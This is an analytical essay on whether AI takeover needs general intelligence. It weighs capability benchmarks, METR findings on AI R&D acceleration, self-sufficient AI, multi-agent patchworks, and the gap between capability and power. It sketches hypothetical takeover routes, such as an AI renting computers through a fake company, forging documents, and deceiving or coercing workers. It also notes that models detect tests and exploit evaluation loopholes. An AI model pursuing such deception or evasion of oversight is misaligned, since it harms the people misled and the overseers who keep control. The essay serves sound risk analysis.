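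Some of the tests are also only loosely related to the abilities they are meant to measure. In MakeMeSay, one model tries to trick another into saying a code word, which is very different from persuading a general to mutiny. ForecastBench measures how well a model predicts events, but someone can predict elections well without knowing how to win them. According to the site, its scores may not perfectly reflect the underlying dangerous abilities.

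### How much ability is dangerous?

Even with a perfect test, we would not know what score is dangerous. TakeOverBench originally gave full marks for long-horizon planning to a system able to complete tasks that take humans eight hours, with a 50% success rate. Within weeks, a METR staff member objected online that METR did not consider eight hours enough autonomy for a takeover and was using 40 hours as a working lower bound.

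The staff member then softened this considerably, calling forty hours more like an initial guess at a warning level for systems that might spread beyond human control or speed up AI research tenfold. The staff member didn't know exactly how METR had arrived at the figure, but reasoned that people can't start a viable company using plans that take only a week of work, and that an AI taking over would have to do something comparable while constantly evading detection. To manage that with a 40-hour horizon, the AI would have to exploit its advantages over people and overcome weaknesses such as poor performance against opponents.

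The site switched to 40 hours on January 29. Claude Opus 4.5's score of 12% corresponds to 4.8 hours, which would have been 60% on the old scale. The switch therefore made the same model look much further from dangerous.

By November, METR had measured the best models' time horizon at about 40 hours, or a working week, so these models would now score close to full marks on the stricter scale too. If 40 hours is a warning level, we have roughly reached it. But models succeed only half the time at this horizon, and the tests mostly use well-specified tasks without opponents, so the result doesn't show that any system can plan a takeover.

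TakeOverBench's creators acknowledged at its launch that they don't know where the danger thresholds are. They added that even if they did, researchers couldn't always reliably measure whether a system had crossed one.

In *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, an analysis for the think tank CSIS, Musheno argues that thresholds are hard to set because an impressive skill becomes a dangerous capability only when it substantially weakens something that stands between a particular actor and a particular harm. On this view, how dangerous a system is when it scores 68% on a test of self-proliferation depends on which steps it failed. If one of them is a step that no plan can avoid, the system still can't self-proliferate, unless a hired helper could do the missing steps for a few hundred dollars. The threshold also moves when defenders improve their security, even if the AI stays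 the same.

### Seven abilities at once

A scenario that needs seven abilities needs all of them together. Suppose that a system has an 80% chance of being good enough at each one when the plan calls for it. If the seven chances are independent, the probability that it is good enough at all of them is

0.8^7 ≈ 21%.

If the abilities rise and fall together, so that a system good enough at one is good enough at all, the probability is 80%. More generally, if the chances for *n* abilities are *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, then

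max(0, *p*₁ + … + *p*ₙ − (*n* − 1)) ≤ P(all) ≤ the smallest *p*.

If a system has seven abilities that each succeed 80% of the time, the chance that all seven succeed together could be as low as zero. This would happen if the failures were spread out so that at least one ability failed on every attempt.

| Scenario | Number of abilities at 80% each | All, if independent | All, if they rise and fall together |
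|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | 7 | 21% | 80% |
| Persuasion | 6 | 26% | 80% |
| Collusion | 3 | 51% | 80% |
| Self-improvement | 1 | 80% | 80% |

If the seven abilities are independent, a system would need about a 91% chance of being good enough at each one to have an even chance of being good enough at all of them.

Forum participants who commented on *The bullseye framework* argued about whether an AI could be close to the best in every relevant area. Their underlying disagreement was about how strongly these abilities are correlated, and both views have some merit. Companies train one model to do many things, so a better model usually improves across the board, and a model that misreads its situation is likely to fail at several things at once. But one ability can still lag far behind the rest. The true figure is probably between 21% and 80%, a range too wide to be very helpful.

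An average score hides the problem. The profiles below all have an average of 80%:

| Chances for the seven abilities | All, if independent | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|
| All at 80% | 21% | 80% |
| Six at 90%, one at 20% | 11% | 20% |
| Six at about 93%, one at 0% | 0% | 0% |

Averages can also hide sudden increases in danger. If the weak ability in the middle profile improves from 20% to 90%, the average rises by only ten points, but the chance of having every ability more than quadruples, from 11% to 48%. The same would be true if a person or another AI system supplied the missing ability, which Shevlane and colleagues said might happen.

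TakeOverBench's scores aren't probabilities that can be put into these formulas. A model that answers 85% of a questionnaire correctly doesn't have an 85% chance of understanding its situation well enough to take over. But the scores do show how uneven the abilities were. The three in the collusion scenario scored 85%, 23% and 12%, so their average of 40% isn't close to any of them.

### Shorter lists

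In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) recommend that governments watch for AI capable of highly sophisticated cyberattacks, expert-level virology or fully autonomous AI research. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They find the term AGI too vague to be useful, because an AI that can't fold clothes or drive a car might not qualify but could still threaten national security. Hendrycks nonetheless led the work on *A Definition of AGI* later that year.

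Each of these three abilities is supposed to be dangerous by itself. Expert virology matters mainly because terrorists could use it. Hacking could help terrorists too, and it could let an AI agent that somebody had deliberately released steal money and copy itself into scattered data centers. Autonomous research could produce systems that improve faster than anyone can make them safe. An AI wouldn't need any of the three abilities for the gradual loss of control that Hendrycks and colleagues also describe, in which companies and armies come to depend on AI so heavily that switching it off would do them too much harm.

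Daniel Kokotajlo, who later helped write the list of nine, considered an even shorter list in *Persuasion Tools* (2020). The post is about software that could find the most convincing arguments for any conclusion and any audience. In the subtitle, he asked whether this might mean "AI takeover without AGI or agency", but in the post he expected persuasion tools to improve slowly and defenses to improve as well, so that people's collective reasoning would get worse, but not massively.

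A reader asked Kokotajlo why he had called this a takeover. The reader thought someone could perhaps argue that a narrow AI with goals might take over, though they hadn't seen that argument made. They couldn't see why an AI without goals would want to. Kokotajlo replied that the phrase "without AGI or agency" had been a mistake and that he didn't remember why he wrote it.

Kokotajlo still thought a strange case might count as an AI takeover. In it, some people jokingly set a persuasion tool to make its users want as many paperclips as possible, then try it on themselves. It works, and they keep using it so that they won't change their minds. Their movement grows and conquers the world to make paperclips. People do all the planning and fighting, but for a goal no human would have chosen. Kokotajlo called this very unrealistic, though he expected many people to use such tools to become more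 committed to what they already believed.

Even the paperclip case hardly seems like an AI takeover, because the tool never decides anything. Persuasion alone gives power to the tool's user, or to whichever ideology they already held. To be in charge itself, an AI would have to plan, as APS systems do, so Kokotajlo was right to withdraw the phrase.

### What outside assessors have found

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concluded in February that current systems lacked the capabilities to cause a loss of control, but were improving in relevant areas such as working autonomously. It also found that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, so developers might release a model without noticing a dangerous ability. High situational awareness is therefore a reason to trust a model's other scores less, since a model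 that can detect a test could hide its abilities.

A newer assessment, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, is somewhat less reassuring. The reviewers agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its models as of July 15 were low, but they thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The review covers only risks from automated research, so it doesn't settle whether the models had the abilities in the other scenarios. METR saw a private version of Anthropic's report, and Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the review, so outsiders can't check all of the reasoning.

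### Is skill at AI research enough?

If AI systems could do AI research without people, they might acquire whatever other abilities a takeover required. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine 10,000 copies of an AI working day and night, each doing world-class research at 100 times human speed, which would be equivalent to a million human researchers. They assume this would speed up AI development only tenfold, which would still fit a decade of development into a year. They think people would lose control by default if they started such a process at full speed with today's safeguards.

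They distinguish this fully autonomous research from AI that merely assists human researchers. So far, the evidence is about assistance. The most detailed study is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent 11 weeks examining the company's test results, computing power, staffing and AI use, and interviewed about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) and *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) summarize the findings.

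The investigators used an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power doesn't explain the change, and guesses that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace has doubled and the contributions add up, Anthropic would be progressing about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI's help, instead of twice as fast.

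The 80% figure is the least certain part. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR says much of this evidence could be interpreted in several ways. The results also apply mainly to well-specified tasks. When METR included models from all developers, the speed-up fell to 1.4 times.

*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a blogger's running thread, offers a different explanation. OpenAI's progress on a similar index roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when the company introduced models trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length. AI agents were then too weak to have caused this. Anthropic's progress sped up by about the same factor, but not until late 2025, and nostalgebraist suspects that the same kind of training was responsible. If AI assistance had caused a further acceleration, we might expect the leading models to be improving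 at four times the original pace, and they aren't. This is a good reason to doubt the 80%, though METR's investigators saw internal evidence that the blogger didn't.

On November 22, OpenAI's chief scientist published another kind of evidence, the company's record of pretraining loss. This loss measures how badly a model that has had only pretraining, and no reinforcement learning, predicts text it hasn't seen. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that all developers should track it.

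Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". We show the model the first three words and look up the probability it gave to "chocolate". We do this for every token (a word or piece of a word) in the test text, take the natural logarithm of each probability, average them and reverse the sign:

*L* = −(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*ᵢ.

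The result, *L*, is called the loss or log-perplexity, and lower is better. It is easier to interpret as *e*^(−*L*), a kind of average probability that the model gave to the right token. The losses below are OpenAI's, from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026).

| Model | Log-perplexity | Average probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
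| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| Model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| Where OpenAI expects further transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | about 50% |

OpenAI tested the models on its own code. Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and has fallen by 0.156 a year since then, 7.1 times as fast. At the new rate, the loss would take about five or six months to fall from 0.76 to the range where OpenAI expects further transformative abilities, compared with around three years at the old rate. Pachocki thinks AI could conceivably bring an avalanche of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027.

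The curve doesn't show that AI caused the drop. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the LessWrong user gw thinks the most likely explanation is that OpenAI failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of human research at once, with plenty of spare computing power. If so, the company was catching up, and the fast rate may not last. gw doesn't claim to have proved this, but argues that METR should have treated it as the default explanation.

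The curve could also be a misleading measure of ability. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) mentions the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the curve's shape is an artifact of the measurement, though the blog's author doubts this. Two indexes based on test scores show no matching break in trend. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR researchers hypothesize that this is because models differ in how well they use additional output.

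Pachocki also hopes to use loss to set danger thresholds. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes a proposal in which companies would agree on limits based on loss and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded by publishing the company's loss curve, but he warns that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning. Don't Worry About the Vase points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses despite coming out almost three years apart. A limit based on loss alone would therefore have missed nearly all of OpenAI's progress in between. Nobody knows which abilities will appear at which loss, either. Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked that nobody on Earth had predicted where they would fall on OpenAI's chart.

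Even if AI is speeding up AI research, the speedup might not sustain itself. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) divides the feedback loop into three links: better AI does more research work, more research work adds up to more total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. Suppose an improvement of one unit leads through these links to a further *g* units, which lead to *g*² more, and so on. If *g* is below one, the total is 1/(1 − *g*), so a *g* of 0.5 doubles the original improvement and a *g* of 0.9 multiplies it by ten. If *g* is one or more, the successive improvements never shrink. METR's findings suggest that *g* is above zero, but a takeover by self-improvement probably requires it to stay near or above one for some time.

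Davidson thinks the findings make it much more likely that AI will soon fully automate AI research. He is less sure about what would happen next. A doubling of pace shows that a large speed-up is possible despite a shortage of computing power for experiments, but the shortage could still become a problem later, when AI researchers have far more ideas than chips to test them on. He now considers an intelligence explosion moderately more likely, but far from inevitable.

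## Would a system with all those abilities be generally intelligent after all?

In an everyday sense of "general", it probably would. A system that could take control of human affairs and keep it would have to be good at so many different things that most people would call it generally intelligent. A skeptic can use this to defend the generality premise, the claim that a takeover would require general intelligence, by posing a dilemma:

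1. If a system has only a narrow set of abilities, it is too weak to take over.
2. If its abilities are broad enough for a takeover, it has general intelligence under another name.

The skeptic can argue that a system lacking any of the listed abilities could not take over, and that a system with all of them would be generally intelligent. Takeover would then require general intelligence, and replacing "AGI" with a list of abilities would only avoid the word. Both halves of this dilemma are quite plausible, but the second helps the skeptic less than it seems to.

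### Are narrow systems too weak?

A program that was superb at finding security flaws and useless at everything else could do enormous damage, but it couldn't govern anything. Someone would have to choose its targets, use what it stole and deal with the police.

This may be why Transformer concedes, without arguing for it, that loss of control depends on AGI. It expects the first society-wide harms to come from systems that are superhuman in one dangerous area and mediocre everywhere else. In a bioweapon attack or cyberattack, a person has the motive and the plan and uses the AI for expertise. An AI acting against everyone's wishes has nobody to make up for its weaknesses unless it can recruit someone.

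The shortest list, which contains only skill at AI research, doesn't escape the dilemma. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, denies that automating AI research would be enough for superintelligence. If he is right, a system with this one skill might remain an excellent AI researcher with no particular power over anyone. Otherwise, the system would acquire many other abilities before it took over, and so would no longer be narrow. A skeptic can accept either outcome without giving up the generality premise.

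The scenario in which AI systems already in powerful positions collude is more of a problem for the first half of the dilemma. A system needs less ability to take over if people have already handed it more power. If people had put AI in charge of armies and banks, fairly limited systems might be able to stop people from taking back control.

### Opponents who change the game

Without that kind of head start, an AI would have to outwit people who were trying to stop it. Unlike a chess opponent, who has to make legal moves, they could pass a new law, call in an ally or cut the power.

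Suppose an AI secretly rents computers through a fake company. A tax inspector notices a missing return, so the AI forges one. The inspector then asks to meet the director, so the AI hires an actor, who gets nervous and calls a newspaper, and now the AI has to deal with journalists. It needs to know something about tax, hiring, stage fright and the press, and it couldn't have rehearsed for all of these problems.

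In an ordinary job, a system can often avoid the tasks it does badly, but opponents will look for those tasks. If they discover that an AI is very bad at live conversation, they will insist on meeting in person. Deception and political strategy therefore require the ability to handle unforeseen situations, which is close to what Chollet means by intelligence.

How much of this ability a takeover requires depends on the opposition. A system that attracted little attention, or that acted before anyone could respond, would face fewer surprises. Human coup leaders also don't need to be able to do every job in the country, because they have advisers and soldiers.

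### Could AI run the world's machines?

Lasting control also depends on something more mundane, which is keeping power stations and chip factories running.

In her January essay *Self-sufficient AI*, Cotra (2026) proposes tracking how close machines are to managing all this without humans. Her milestone is a "completely self-sufficient AI population", a set of AI systems together with the chips, power supply, factories and robots that support them. Such a population could keep making more copies of itself indefinitely even if every human died.

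To survive, such a population would need robots to maintain the power grid and the data centers. It might make its first extra copies just by improving its software, but after that it would have to mine very pure quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch those into chips and construct buildings to house them. Over longer periods it would have to replace exhausted sources of raw materials and protect itself from threats such as geomagnetic storms. Cotra says today's systems clearly can't do this.

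The milestone also depends on what people have built. An AI might have the skills to run a power station but be unable to do so because no robots work there. Cotra thinks this makes the milestone more useful for forecasting, because she expects the AI industry to automate its own production as soon as it can.

Cotra's essay is good evidence for the second half of the dilemma. She tries to avoid the term "AGI", which she thinks people have watered down, but she notes that Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, had proposed something similar to her milestone as a working definition of AGI. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, her debate with the journalist Timothy B. Lee, Lee asked how machines would learn the chip industry's tacit knowledge, which experienced workers have never written down. Cotra answered that companies might train AI on those jobs, or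 that AI might become "really generally intelligent" and work things out by experiment.

LeCun's remarks about robots matter much more here than they did for hacking. Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, reports that he considers large language models a dead end. If he is right that machines can't deal with the physical world, they might run a successful propaganda campaign but later shut down because none could replace a broken pump.

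Lee raises two more problems with robots. Human hands have many touch sensors and can apply exactly the right amount of force, which is difficult for robots. Human bodies also last for decades, while a prototype robot may need repairs after a few days. Lee once visited a company whose sidewalk delivery robots worked so well that he expected to see them everywhere soon. Six years later the company had grown, but the robots still weren't everywhere. Cotra replies that humanoid robots are probably held back more by bad "brains" than by bad bodies, as she thinks self-driving cars were. If so, better AI would remove much of the problem.

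Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years, while Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years. Lee's median estimate is 50 years, and he leaves a 10% or 20% chance that it never happens.

Lee's argument about tacit knowledge creates a problem for the skeptic, though. He imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears, leaving behind the machines and the textbooks, and he thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Those people would have plenty of general intelligence but lack a large amount of specific knowledge. Self-sufficiency and general intelligence therefore can't be the same thing, even if self-sufficiency requires a good deal of general intelligence.

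### Workers it could hire

A takeover may not require self-sufficiency, because an AI that ruled us could make us work for it. It would need to manage without us if it killed everyone.

Researchers at the RAND Corporation studied the deadlier case. Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, by the team's leader, Michael Vermeer, lists four things an AI would need to cause human extinction:

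- an objective of causing extinction
- control over the physical systems that pose the threat, such as weapons or chemical plants
- the ability to persuade people to help and to hide what it was doing for long enough
- the ability to carry on without people to support it

The team concluded that an AI lacking any one of these abilities would fail. But extinction is in some ways a much harder goal than control. Vermeer points out that a disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, whereas a takeover need not kill anybody. A takeover seems to require something like the second and third abilities, but it could do without the fourth for as long as enough people kept working.

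Cotra accepts this. She thinks AI systems could plausibly take over and keep firm control while depending on humans for key physical tasks. They might also manipulate or coerce people into building the infrastructure that would later make them self-sufficient. An AI could pay an electrician to wire a data center without saying who the customer was, or deceive a construction company about what the building was for.

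In the debate, Cotra asked about a weaker milestone, in which people wearing head cameras and earpieces do the physical work while an AI directs them. Lee agreed that this could become possible a decade or more before robots could replace people, but he hoped nobody would put up with it.

They differ on how many people it would take. Cotra guesses that today's AI systems depend on tens of millions of people. If the number were 50 million and machines learned to do 99% of those people's work, the systems would still need 500,000 of them. To need only 5,000, machines would have to do 99.99% of the work. These numbers matter to Cotra because a few thousand people might be coerced or join willingly, which is much harder to imagine with tens of millions.

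Lee doubts that the number could fall to thousands, partly because the leftover jobs are scattered. If a mine in Chile needs a person for the last 1% of the work, that person has to be in Chile. For a long time, then, an AI that had taken over might have to keep much of the world economy running and enough of its workers cooperating. This is a serious constraint, but more on the AI's power over people than on how many tasks it can do itself.

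### Teams of specialists

A skeptic might still doubt that any one machine could be good at politics, deception, engineering and everything else on the list. But no single machine would need all those abilities if several could divide the work.

K. Eric Drexler (2019) develops this idea at length in *Reframing Superintelligence*. He describes "comprehensive AI services", a growing collection of systems that each provide some service. Some coordinate the others, and some develop new services when people ask for them. A translation service might know a great deal of chemistry and history but use it only to translate a text, and its job ends when the translation is done.

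Drexler offered this as a less dangerous path than building a single agent with open-ended goals. Developers could test each service thoroughly before releasing it, and services could check one another's work. People would get nearly everything they wanted from AI, so they would have little reason to build the riskier agent. He also thought competition would give leaders little incentive to hand strategic decisions to machines, because speed matters less for those decisions and people can evaluate the advice.

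Citing Drexler to show that specialists could take over therefore requires care. A collection of translators and designers may be extremely capable without having any plan to take power. To resemble one of Carlsmith's APS systems, it would also need to plan as a whole and understand the uses of power. Drexler did think that someone might use the services to build a dangerous agent, or that the services might interact in ways that made them behave like one, and he called for more study of how to prevent this.

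His proposal does not avoid the second half of the dilemma either, because the collection of services has to be general even though no single service does. Its subtitle is "Comprehensive AI Services as General Intelligence", and he writes that the "C" for "comprehensive" is "effectively equivalent to the 'G' in AGI".

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind reach a similar view in *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025). They call such a collection a "patchwork AGI". In their example, one agent finds a company's filings, another extracts the figures, a third analyzes them, and a coordinating agent assembles a financial report that none could have produced alone. People might also fill gaps, including physical ones. Tomašev and colleagues would still count the result as a patchwork AGI "in a weaker sense" if the agents set the objectives and did the coordinating. They worry that nobody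 would notice a patchwork AGI at first, and that a better coordinator could bring one about quite suddenly.

How much a team gains depends on whether its members have different strengths. Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *Organizing Intelligence*, show this with a simple model of a firm. (Legg is the same Shane Legg who helped to introduce the term AGI.) The firm needs coding and writing, and its competence is

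*L* = 2 / (1/*a* + 1/*b*),

where *a* and *b* are its members' average skills at the two tasks. A coder with scores of 9 and 1 has a competence of only 1.8, because the weaker skill holds back the stronger one. A writer with the opposite scores also gets 1.8. A firm with equal numbers of each has average scores of 5 and 5, which give it a competence of 5. A firm of coders stays at 1.8 however many it hires.

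Copies of one AI model are like those coders because they all have the same gaps. If one copy misjudges how voters will react, a thousand copies will probably misjudge it too. Hiring a person who has the missing skill can help more than improving the AI at what it already does well.

The model treats coordination as a separate ability, *c*, that determines how large a firm can usefully get. With the numbers in their example, output per worker is highest at a size of

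*m* = 1.75 / (1 − *c*) − 1.

That gives six workers if *c* is 0.75 and 34 if it is 0.95. If *c* is above 1, a bigger firm is always more productive per worker. Imas and colleagues think AI might raise *c* above 1, because copies of a model can pass their complete working state to one another, which people can't do. They stress that their scenarios follow from assumptions and aren't forecasts.

So far, AI agents have coordinated rather badly. Imas and colleagues cite research from 2025 in which teams of language models failed on 41% to 87% of tasks, and other research in which adding agents worsened performance on step-by-step planning by 39% to 70%. Those systems are now old, but in September 2026 the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown attributed less than a tenth of recent breakthroughs to coordination between agents.

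Someone planning a takeover with specialists would need a coordinator that knows enough about each job to choose the right specialist and recognize a bad answer. The coordinator would therefore need some of the generality that the specialists lack.

### The system that can't fold laundry

Suppose a system writes software better than any person, persuades people as well as the best politicians and makes excellent plans for projects that last years. It does other desk work about as well as a typical professional, but it can't fold laundry, even when controlling a good robot.

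Whether the system is AGI depends on the definition, and definitions differ even within Google DeepMind. Tomašev and colleagues define AGI as a general-purpose system that can do any task humans can routinely perform. The system doesn't meet this definition because it can't fold laundry, which is a routine task. Another Google DeepMind definition requires AI to be "at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks". The system meets this one, since folding laundry is hardly a cognitive task and "most" would allow an exception anyway. The second definition is one of six collected by Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member.

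If a system can't fold laundry, the reason affects whether it could take over. It might have trouble only with cloth, which is floppy and hard to predict, but still be able to use a robot to repair an electrical transformer. Its trouble with laundry then wouldn't hinder a takeover. Or it might be unable to do physical work in general, in which case it couldn't repair the transformer either and would need people for as long as it needed electricity.

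| Test | Trouble only with cloth | Trouble with all physical work |
|---|---|---|
| Can do any task humans routinely perform | Fails | Fails |
| At least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks | Passes | Passes |
| Has the skills to seek power through computers and people | Yes | Yes |
| Could stay in power with human workers | Yes, if enough of them cooperate | Yes, if enough of them cooperate |
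| Could stay in power without human workers | Perhaps, with enough robots | No |

The "yes" answers are about skills and don't mean that an attempt would succeed. Neither definition separates the two versions of the system, although only one of them could ever manage without humans. A third version might be weaker still. If LeCun's diagnosis is correct, the system may be bad at laundry because it can't predict what happens when objects move. It would also struggle to direct an inexperienced worker through an earpiece, because it wouldn't understand what the camera showed. It could still employ engineers who already knew their jobs, as many factory owners do.

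Toner thinks people should stop arguing about which systems count as AGI. She compares the concept to a fuzzy cloud. When all existing AI was narrow, people could point at the cloud from a distance and understand one another. Today's systems are inside it, past some people's definitions and well short of others', and because their abilities are so uneven, the definitions may come true many years apart. She would replace the term with specific milestones, chosen according to what the speaker expects to change:

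- fully automated AI research, which could set off an intelligence explosion
- AI as adaptable as humans, which could cause massive and permanent job losses
- self-sufficient AI, which could dispense with us
- AI that is conscious or otherwise deserves moral consideration

This would improve the debate about takeover, because people can disagree about robot hands or automated research and know what they are disagreeing about. But the debate would still involve generality. "As adaptable as humans" is part of what people have always meant by general intelligence, and Toner mentions that some people already use "AGI" for AI that could run civilization without us.

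### What the skeptic gets back

The second half of the dilemma is therefore roughly right. A takeover would probably require a system, or a team of systems, with wide-ranging skills and the ability to adapt to surprises, except where people have already handed AI systems a great deal of power. Many people would reasonably call that general intelligence, and in this sense the generality premise still holds.

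But a skeptic who wins this point can't then argue that general intelligence is impossible, because well-run governments and large companies already have roughly the breadth in question. LeCun's count of possible tasks and the No Free Lunch theorem don't rule out that breadth, and the goal he and his co-authors recommend in place of AGI requires at least as much.

The distance argument is stronger. A skeptic can say that a takeover requires adaptability and a lot of physical work, and that machines are still poor at both, so the danger is some way off. Someone who shares Lee's expectations could think it is decades away, at least for an AI that needs no human workers. An AI that relies on human workers could be dangerous much sooner, so the slow progress of robots is only partly reassuring.

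Cotra would like someone to go through the whole process of making and powering AI chips, count the people it still needs and track how the number changes.

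## Do abilities give an AI system power?

Abilities alone don't give an AI system power. A system could be the world's best hacker, negotiator and military planner and still have no influence if it ran on a disconnected computer and nobody acted on its advice. Its power depends largely on what people connect it to and let it do. This is the skeptics' best objection because it applies equally whether the danger is called AGI, superintelligence or a list of abilities, and it doesn't require doubting how capable machines will become.

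### Capability and power

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor develop the objection in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They use "capability" to mean how well a system solves the tasks people set it, which is a property of the system. They use "power" to mean the ability to change one's environment, which also depends on the environment.

Skeptics think people often confuse an AI system's abilities with its power. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, defines "powerful AI" partly by what it can do, such as proving unsolved theorems, and partly by what it does in the world, such as ordering materials and giving people directions. A laboratory can test whether a model proves theorems, but whoever controls the bank account decides whether the model may order materials.

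On this view, a loss of control takes two steps:

1. As AI systems become more capable, they gain more and more power.
2. The powerful systems then act against human interests.

People who fear superintelligence tend to think it is almost impossible to stop highly capable AI systems from gaining power, so they hope alignment will keep powerful systems from causing harm. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather prevent AI systems from gaining that power. They expect capabilities to keep increasing indefinitely, but they think people can choose to keep AI as a tool at any level of capability.

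Replacing AGI with a list of abilities doesn't answer the skeptics. Even full marks on tests of the nine capabilities listed by Shevlane and colleagues, which include political strategy and cyber-offense, would show only what a system could do if it had the opportunity. Carlsmith's definition covers tasks that bring significant power in today's world, but how much power they bring depends on who performs them. Skill at military strategy gives much more power to a general with an army than to a chatbot whose advice the general can ignore. Carlsmith allows for this by treating deployment and the failure to correct dangerous systems as separate premises. The superforecasters disagreed with him most about whether people would correct the problem in time.

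The distinction between abilities and power is least helpful for abilities that can be used to get access. A chess program can't use its skill at chess to get out of its computer, but an AI that is good enough at hacking can enter a network without permission, and one that is good enough at persuasion can get people to let it in. Much therefore depends on how good AI gets at hacking and persuasion.

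Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests. They pointed out that tests of AI persuasion usually ask people to give up very little, such as a £20 bonus that would go to charity. That criticism of the tests is fair, but an AI often wouldn't need this kind of persuasion, because it could offer people something they wanted. If it paid an electrician to wire a data center, for example, he wouldn't be acting against his interests as far as he could tell.

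### Why people might stay in charge

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly through the economy. They distinguish inventing new methods from making useful products, and both from the long process in which people and organizations change how they work. The gains from electricity, for example, hardly showed up in productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings around production lines, reorganize the work and train people differently.

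Progress is slower still when mistakes can lose money or kill people. AlphaZero could learn chess in a few hours by playing against itself because losing a practice game harms nobody. Self-driving cars also improved by practicing, but it took more than two decades because engineers couldn't let them learn by crashing. Narayanan and Kapoor call the underlying problem a gap between capability and reliability. According to the Berkman Klein Center (2026), a paper on AI agents that they co-wrote with others recommends measuring reliability separately from accuracy because reliability has lagged behind.

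*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) objects to figures on how many people have access to AI. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered models that reason at length, fewer than 1% of its users were using them on any given day. A survey found that most American doctors used AI, but this included transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% the year before.

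Businesses also have a reason to supervise AI, since a company will usually have to pay for its system's expensive mistakes. Where this isn't enough, Narayanan and Kapoor want regulators to step in. Doctors already face malpractice suits, professional codes and rules on medical devices. AI systems may never be given some kinds of power. We don't let machines run large medical experiments on people, so no machine can fully replace a medical researcher, however much biology it knows.

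Narayanan and Kapoor therefore argue that AGI isn't a milestone. The builders of the atomic bomb could see at once that it worked, and it changed the world within weeks. If a company announced tomorrow that it had built AGI, its system would have the same access to banks, laboratories and weapons as the day before. People would have to grant any further access one decision at a time, and they could stop or reverse course. So Narayanan and Kapoor reject the idea of a critical point after which humanity can't feasibly stay in control.

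### What if AI improves itself?

The two researchers concede that recursive self-improvement, the feedback loop behind an intelligence explosion, might be possible and might speed up progress in AI methods without limit. They think it deserves early warning systems, and they planned to turn their project for testing AI agents into one that detects when agents cross important thresholds. In a footnote in the guide, they admit that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves self-improvement.

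Even so, they don't expect self-improvement to produce an all-powerful machine. Many of the limits on a system's power, such as lack of access to a laboratory, lie outside the system, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. In his July keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) said the framework was correct "unless and until" some discontinuity such as self-improvement arrived. He took the possibility seriously but wasn't very worried about it.

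This reply works well if the system is improving at physics or mathematics, but less well if it is improving at hacking, because a self-improving hacker may well be able to steal the key. A laboratory's security depends partly on how skilled its attackers are, so some external limits weaken as the system improves. Other limits stay in place. Cotra's self-sufficient AI population would need many robot factories, and hacking can't build them.

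### Does slow adoption protect us from takeover?

The argument that AI will spread slowly is much stronger as a claim about the economy than as a reason to doubt takeover, because a takeover would not require AI to spread through the whole economy. Even if every dentist and accountant ignored AI for 30 years, a system could still seize power through a few companies or armies that used it.

Kapoor and Narayanan made much the same point about human criminals in May 2026, in the newsletter *AI as Normal Technology*, which shares the essay's name. They wrote that an attacker can cause harm without going through the slow process of organizational adoption, so they base their views on misuse on a different argument, about whether a new capability helps attackers or defenders more. A misaligned AI would also be an attacker, and wouldn't have to wait for a hospital to retrain its staff before breaking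 into the hospital's computers.

Doing harm is easier than ruling, however, and slow-moving institutions could get in the way of an AI that still needed human workers.

Oversight has a similar weakness, which is that an average can look good while the exceptions cause the trouble. Suppose that 100 companies use powerful agents and each has a 99% chance of supervising them properly. If their chances are independent, the probability that all of them do so is

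0.99^100 ≈ 37%.

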